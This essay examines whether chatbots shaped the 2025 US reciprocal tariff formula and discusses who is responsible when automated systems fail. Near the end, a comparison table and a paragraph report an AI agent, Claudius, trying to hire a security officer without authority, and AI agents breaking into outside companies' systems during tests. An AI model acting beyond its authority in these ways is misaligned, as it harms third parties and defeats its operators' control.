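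The rates didn't come from other countries' tariffs. For each country, the administration took the American trade deficit, divided it by American imports from that country, and halved the result. It charged 10% wherever this came to less:

tariff = ½ × (imports − exports) / imports, or 10% if that is higher

In 2024 the United States sold Cambodia $321.6 million of goods and bought $12.7 billion from it, according to Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations*. The deficit was about $12.4 billion, or 97% of imports. The White House presented this 97% as the tariff that Cambodia charged on American goods, and set its own tariff at 49%. The other rows below use figures from Cole's *Trump's Reciprocal Tariff Calculations Are Nonsense, Will Punish Mutually Beneficial Trade*.

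| | US exports ($bn) | US imports ($bn) | Deficit as a share of imports | Tariff announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 0.3 | 12.7 | 97% | 49% |
| Vietnam | 13.1 | 136.6 | 90% | 46% |
| European Union | 370.2 | 605.8 | 39% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 79.9 | 68.1 | No deficit | 10% |

A trade deficit with a country is poor evidence of that country's trade barriers. Cole imagines three countries, one with spare sugar, one with spare wheat and one with spare lumber. Each buys what it lacks from one neighbour and sells its surplus to the other. If the amounts are equal, all three have balanced trade overall. But each buys from a neighbour that buys nothing back, so under the American formula each would put a 50% tariff on that neighbour. Cole adds that the United States imports rubber and coffee from Indonesia largely because they grow better there.

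Because the formula uses only trade totals, a policy change could lower a country's rate only after it had affected trade. In the week before the tariffs, India announced that it would scrap a 6% tax on foreign companies' advertising revenue, but it still got a rate of 26%.

### The official version

After the journalist James Surowiecki worked out the rule from the announced rates, the White House objected and published a more complicated formula. It appears in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a document from the Office of the United States Trade Representative. With ε as a positive number, the formula is

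tariff = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Here φ is how much import prices rise for each percentage point of tariff, and ε is how much imports fall for each 1% rise in their price. A tariff of one percentage point therefore cuts imports by ε × φ per cent. The formula finds the tariff that would cut imports until they equalled exports, assuming nothing else changes. USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, which multiply to 1. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explained that both can then be ignored, leaving the deficit divided by imports.

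AEI's economists argued that φ should have been 0.945. The study USTR cited found that tariffs passed almost fully into import prices but had a less clear effect on retail prices, and USTR used a retail figure. With the correction, Cambodia's tariff falls from 49% to 13%, and most of the other higher rates fall to the 10% minimum.

An unnamed White House official replied that people choose between cars by the price they pay, not the wholesale price. The official added that ε could reasonably have been 2, which would have doubled the tariffs. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) answered that USTR itself had defined φ by import prices, and one of the cited study's researchers agreed. The official's point about ε was fair, because USTR's document puts recent estimates near 2. Changing both numbers gives Cambodia a rate of about 26%. The choice of numbers could move a country's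 tariff from 13% to 49%, even though the two numbers appeared to cancel out.

### Did officials ask a chatbot?

The main evidence for AI use is that chatbots recommended much the same method. For *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's*, Preston asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would bring each American trade deficit to zero. All four suggested a version of dividing the deficit by imports, and Grok and Claude also suggested halving the result. When Computing asked ChatGPT for a specific calculation, without asking for an easy one, ChatGPT proposed a similar method that gave 67.3% for China, almost exactly the White House's 67%.

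Other people got slightly different answers. Some of the replies quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* (2025) divide the deficit by total trade (imports plus exports). This hardly changes the result for Cambodia, because it imports so little from the United States. For the European Union, it would have given a tariff of 12% instead of 20%, so the administration can't have used that version.

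The people who ran these tests also knew which formula they were looking for. One widely copied prompt included a request for an easy method, a mention of the trade deficit and a minimum of 10%, which together make up most of the formula. In Computing's test, ChatGPT looked up trade figures online, and a chatbot with web access might have found the formula in that day's news.

A match between the officials' formula and a chatbot's is stronger evidence of AI use when people were unlikely to choose that formula by themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance beforehand that officials would take their formula from a chatbot, and that a chatbot would suggest this one 90% of the time. If officials without a chatbot would have chosen it only 5% of the time, seeing it raises the probability of AI use to 82%. If they would have chosen it half the time, the probability rises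 only to 31%.

Officials might well have chosen it anyway. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) reports that government staff spent weeks preparing options, many of them more sophisticated, and that Trump personally picked this one. The newspaper could not establish who had proposed it, but found it strikingly similar to a method that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had published during the first Trump administration. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reports that Navarro had urged either a flat 25% tariff or a formula based on trade deficits. According to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*, Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan's 2026 book *Regime Change* reports that Trump and Navarro worked out the rates together, after Trump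 had rejected official figures on foreign tariffs and told an aide to look for better ones on Google.

Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and the link to Navarro's earlier writing is weaker than the link to Navarro himself. His *The United States Reciprocal Trade Act* summarises a report from the first administration that proposed charging each country the same tariffs it charged the United States. That is a different rule, though the Post may have had another document in mind. *Vibe Governing*, a post on Rohit Krishnan's blog Strange Loop Canon, suggests that the idea of levelling trade deficits came from a book Navarro published in 2011. Marcus's *Did an LLM help write Trump's trade plan?* reports that a reader asked two chatbots where the formula came from, and both cited Navarro. Chatbots often invent sources, so this is weak support. But if they were right, the match would have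 an innocent explanation, because the officials and the chatbots would both have got the idea from him.

Some people also saw a sign of AI in the list of places, which included the uninhabited Heard and McDonald Islands. Ball's *Were Trump's idiotic tariffs really generated by AI?* attributes this to the list following internet country codes, as a chatbot's might. An opinion piece in Pursuit (2025), a University of Melbourne magazine, gives the simpler explanation that officials exported a list from the Census Bureau, which counts such territories separately. Either way, a careless person could have produced the list without AI. Ball considers the chatbots' answers "nowhere near proof".

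The White House denied using AI, at least for the list. On 6 April a CBS interviewer asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, why the islands were on it and whether the administration had used AI to generate "this". He answered "No. No", according to The Hill's *Lutnick says Trump tariffs on uninhabited islands prevent other countries from using*. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs* treats his answer as covering the calculation too. A White House spokesman had earlier insisted that the administration "literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers", as Roberts (2025) reports in *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*. He was talking about the formula, not AI, and he was wrong, because the formula doesn't contain any such barriers. Since the government misdescribed its own formula, its account of where the formula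 came from isn't reliable.

Marcus answered his own question with "Probably yes", but later reporting makes Navarro, or someone who shared his view of trade deficits, the more likely source. A junior official could still have used a chatbot to draft the document or assemble the list. Nobody has published a chat log, a draft or a witness's account that would settle the question.

### The questions applied to the tariffs

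Whether a competent person would have made the same mistake depends on what they were asked to do. Someone asked to measure other countries' trade barriers would not have used this formula. Government staff had that task, and they spent weeks asking American firms what obstacles they faced abroad. But a person asked for an easy rule to bring every trade deficit to zero might well have written down the same formula and added that it was a bad idea. The main mistake was therefore in the request, whether it went to a person or a chatbot.

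The wrong value of φ was a different kind of mistake, one that a competent economist who had read the cited study would have avoided. The simple formulas that chatbots gave to reporters didn't include φ, so these tests provide no evidence that the error came from AI.

A person could have calculated the rates by hand. Cambodia's takes one subtraction and two divisions, and only a few dozen rates were above the minimum. Unlike in Robodebt, speed contributed almost nothing. A chatbot could still have influenced the choice of formula, perhaps by making a crude idea look respectable, but the president had better methods available to him and chose this one.

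If officials did ask a chatbot, it very likely warned them about specific problems with the formula, rather than giving a general notice that AI can make mistakes. ChatGPT's answer in Tangermann's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* said that the method left out retaliation and supply chains, among other things. Grok's answer mentioned higher costs for American consumers. Gemini gave Preston a page of reasons why the approach could backfire.

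The chatbots' answers to reporters included objections. Without a chatbot, people had to provide the warnings, and few of the president's advisers seem to have done so. The Washington Post found remarkably little dissent. According to *Regime Change*, as recounted by Herald Business, Lutnick pressed the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to defend his office's figures to Trump, and Greer stayed silent.

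Developers probably should train chatbots to challenge the idea that a trade deficit proves unfair treatment before offering a formula, but this would not reliably prevent a repeat. Officials who wanted the formula could still work it out by hand. A better procedure for reviewing the plan would have been more likely to help. Trump settled on the final plan less than three hours before he announced it, and he used emergency powers that allowed the White House to limit outside comment. AEI pointed out the error in φ two days after the announcement, so even a short public review would probably have found it. But a review would have changed the tariffs only if the president had been willing, or obliged, to act on it.

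### The verdict with and without AI

If no official used AI, the tariffs were a bad economic policy that people chose, and there was no AI incident.

If an official did take the formula from a chatbot, the case would meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident, because over-reliance on the chatbot would have contributed indirectly to the harm. People would still have caused most of the harm by asking the wrong question, ignoring the warnings and adopting the answer without a proper check. The chatbot would have contributed by accepting a false premise and producing a number that was easy to use. On Leveson's view of safety, the missing check would be a safety failure, while on the narrow view the chatbot's acceptance of the false premise would be a minor one. With or without AI, the most useful remedy would be an independent review before the tariffs took effect.

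The Washington Examiner article, which assumes that officials did use a chatbot, reaches a similar verdict, blaming the users rather than the technology. It is right about the tariffs but goes too far in arguing that an AI system's output is only as reliable as its input. Developers know that people will ask bad questions, and they can test how their systems respond. In April 2025, the chatbots handled such questions fairly well. Krishnan even thought it would be better if more officials consulted chatbots, provided they read the whole answer.

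Other facts could shift most of the blame to the AI. Suppose chat logs showed that officials had neutrally asked how to measure foreign trade barriers, that a chatbot had recommended the deficit formula without any caveat, and that they had dropped a better plan because of it. A competent adviser given the same brief would have done better than the chatbot. The Pursuit article raises the concern that the government has begun to ask ChatGPT for policy, and suggests that anyone looking for the next recession should check the chat history. Checking it is sound advice for investigators. A government that uses chatbots for serious decisions should keep the prompts and full answers, since a formula alone rarely shows who thought of it.

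The four questions are meant to find the source of a mistake, so they don't work well when the result may have been intended. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula was rigged to get inflated rates* (2025) reports an accusation from AEI that the method was designed to produce high numbers. If so, the "error" in φ was deliberate. Robodebt's documents show that an investigator also has to ask whether there was a mistake at all.

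### When nobody seems to be to blame

Finding the cause of a harm doesn't settle whom to blame for it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. People usually hold someone responsible only if that person knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. A machine that learns from experience can act on rules that its makers didn't write and that neither they nor its users can predict, so no one may have enough knowledge and control to be held responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this responsibility gap.

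The argument has some merit, but blame usually requires less foresight than it assumes. Relying on a system can be reckless because of its known error rate, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error. If the error rate was acceptable and one patient was unlucky, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a careful surgeon loses a patient.

An unpredictable machine creates a real responsibility gap only if nobody had reason to expect the kind of harm it caused, or if the relevant knowledge was so scattered that no person had enough of it. The second condition is more worrying in practice. A developer may know how a model behaves but not how a hospital will use it, while the hospital doesn't know how the model behaves. Each can then truthfully say that it lacked half of the information. They can prevent most of this problem by telling each other what they know before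 the hospital starts to use the model.

There was no responsibility gap over the tariffs, whether or not AI was involved, because the president knew what he was approving and could have refused. But nobody would admit to having proposed the formula. The White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers, its in-house economists. According to AEI, the Council's chairman said someone else in the administration had suggested it, another adviser pointed to USTR, and the treasury secretary denied being involved. Herald Business reports that the book describes Trump blaming Navarro after the criticism began.

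### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator can take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed, and much of the blame fell on them.

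The Uber crash of 2018 shows that an operator can be at fault and still receive far more than her share of the blame, which can make an AI failure hard to tell from a human error. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had disabled the car's emergency braking. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

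The loan officer who signs everything is in a similar position. If the bank's software wrongly refuses hundreds of people, her signature is on every refusal, and the bank can say that a trained employee made each decision. The substitution test gives her some protection. If other competent officers with the same workload would have signed too, dismissing her won't fix the problem.

Wiener feared that leaders would use machines to escape blame, but the administration denied that AI had played a part in the tariffs. Admitting to using a chatbot would have been more embarrassing than defending the formula. Blaming a machine works only while the public respects its judgement, so leaders may do it more often with specialised systems that few people understand than with a chatbot that anyone can try.

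### The person who delegates still has to answer

One reply to both Matthias and Elish is that whoever delegates a decision always remains answerable for it. Moor took this position in 1979, and the IBM maxim likewise starts from the fact that a computer cannot be held accountable. The philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that machines that learn do not inevitably create responsibility gaps. In her view, people decide how to assign responsibility for a technology, and they can refuse arrangements that leave nobody responsible.

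Responsibility for an AI system's error can be simple to assign. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced fare for bereaved passengers after his trip, which was not the airline's policy. When he asked for the difference, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It didn't need to know why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, and ordered the airline to pay because the chatbot was part of its website.

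This reply works best if someone can answer for a decision without being to blame for it. Answering for a decision means explaining it, correcting it and compensating the people it harmed. Employers already have to compensate people for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. If the same rule applied to AI, a system's unpredictability alone would not deny anyone compensation. The bank would also have less reason to use the loan officer as a crumple zone, because it would have to pay whether or not it blamed her.

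This kind of answerability has two weaknesses. First, a small clinic that bought an opaque system may know much less than the developer about the system's faults, and the developer would have little reason to improve the system if the clinic bore the whole loss. The clinic could compensate the patient and then recover some of the money from the developer, if their contract and the law allow this. Second, paying does little to deter people who spend somebody else's money. Taxpayers funded the Robodebt settlements, not the officials who had misled their colleagues. Answerability of this kind fills the gap for victims, but it does not replace finding out which people behaved badly.

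### The same questions for other failures

The table applies the four questions to three failures of older software and one of an AI agent, Claudius, which tried to hire a security officer for its shop although it had no authority to do so.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Knight Capital | Claudius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a competent person have made the same mistake? | Only if told to treat an average as proof | Only if told to treat an average as proof | No, a trader would have noticed that the orders were already filled | No, a manager who knew the limits of her job would have asked first |
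| Would rules or a pencil have done the same? | Both, though much more slowly by hand | Both, for the averaged wages | Written rules did, but nobody could send 4 million orders by hand | Neither, since nobody wrote a rule for it |
| Did people ignore a warning? | Yes, from lawyers, not from the software | None known from the software | Yes, 97 emails, though not designed as alerts | No, Claudius gave none |
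| What would prevent a repeat? | Procedure: evidence of pay for each fortnight | Both: no averaging, and trained staff to decide | Both: a corrected update, and a limit that stops orders | Both: a better model, and approval before any job offer |
| Main cause | People | People | Faulty software and poor controls | The AI system |

Knight Capital's failure had two causes. A correct update would have prevented the loss, and a working limit would have prevented most of it even with the faulty update. Nearly all of the loss required both faults, so it can't be divided between them by percentage. The same is true of the harm done by AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems during badly configured tests. The people who set up the tests could have contained the agents, and agents that respected the limits of their task would have done no harm in the same setting. A developer that finds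 the configuration error should still investigate why its agents attacked, because the next configuration error will probably be different.
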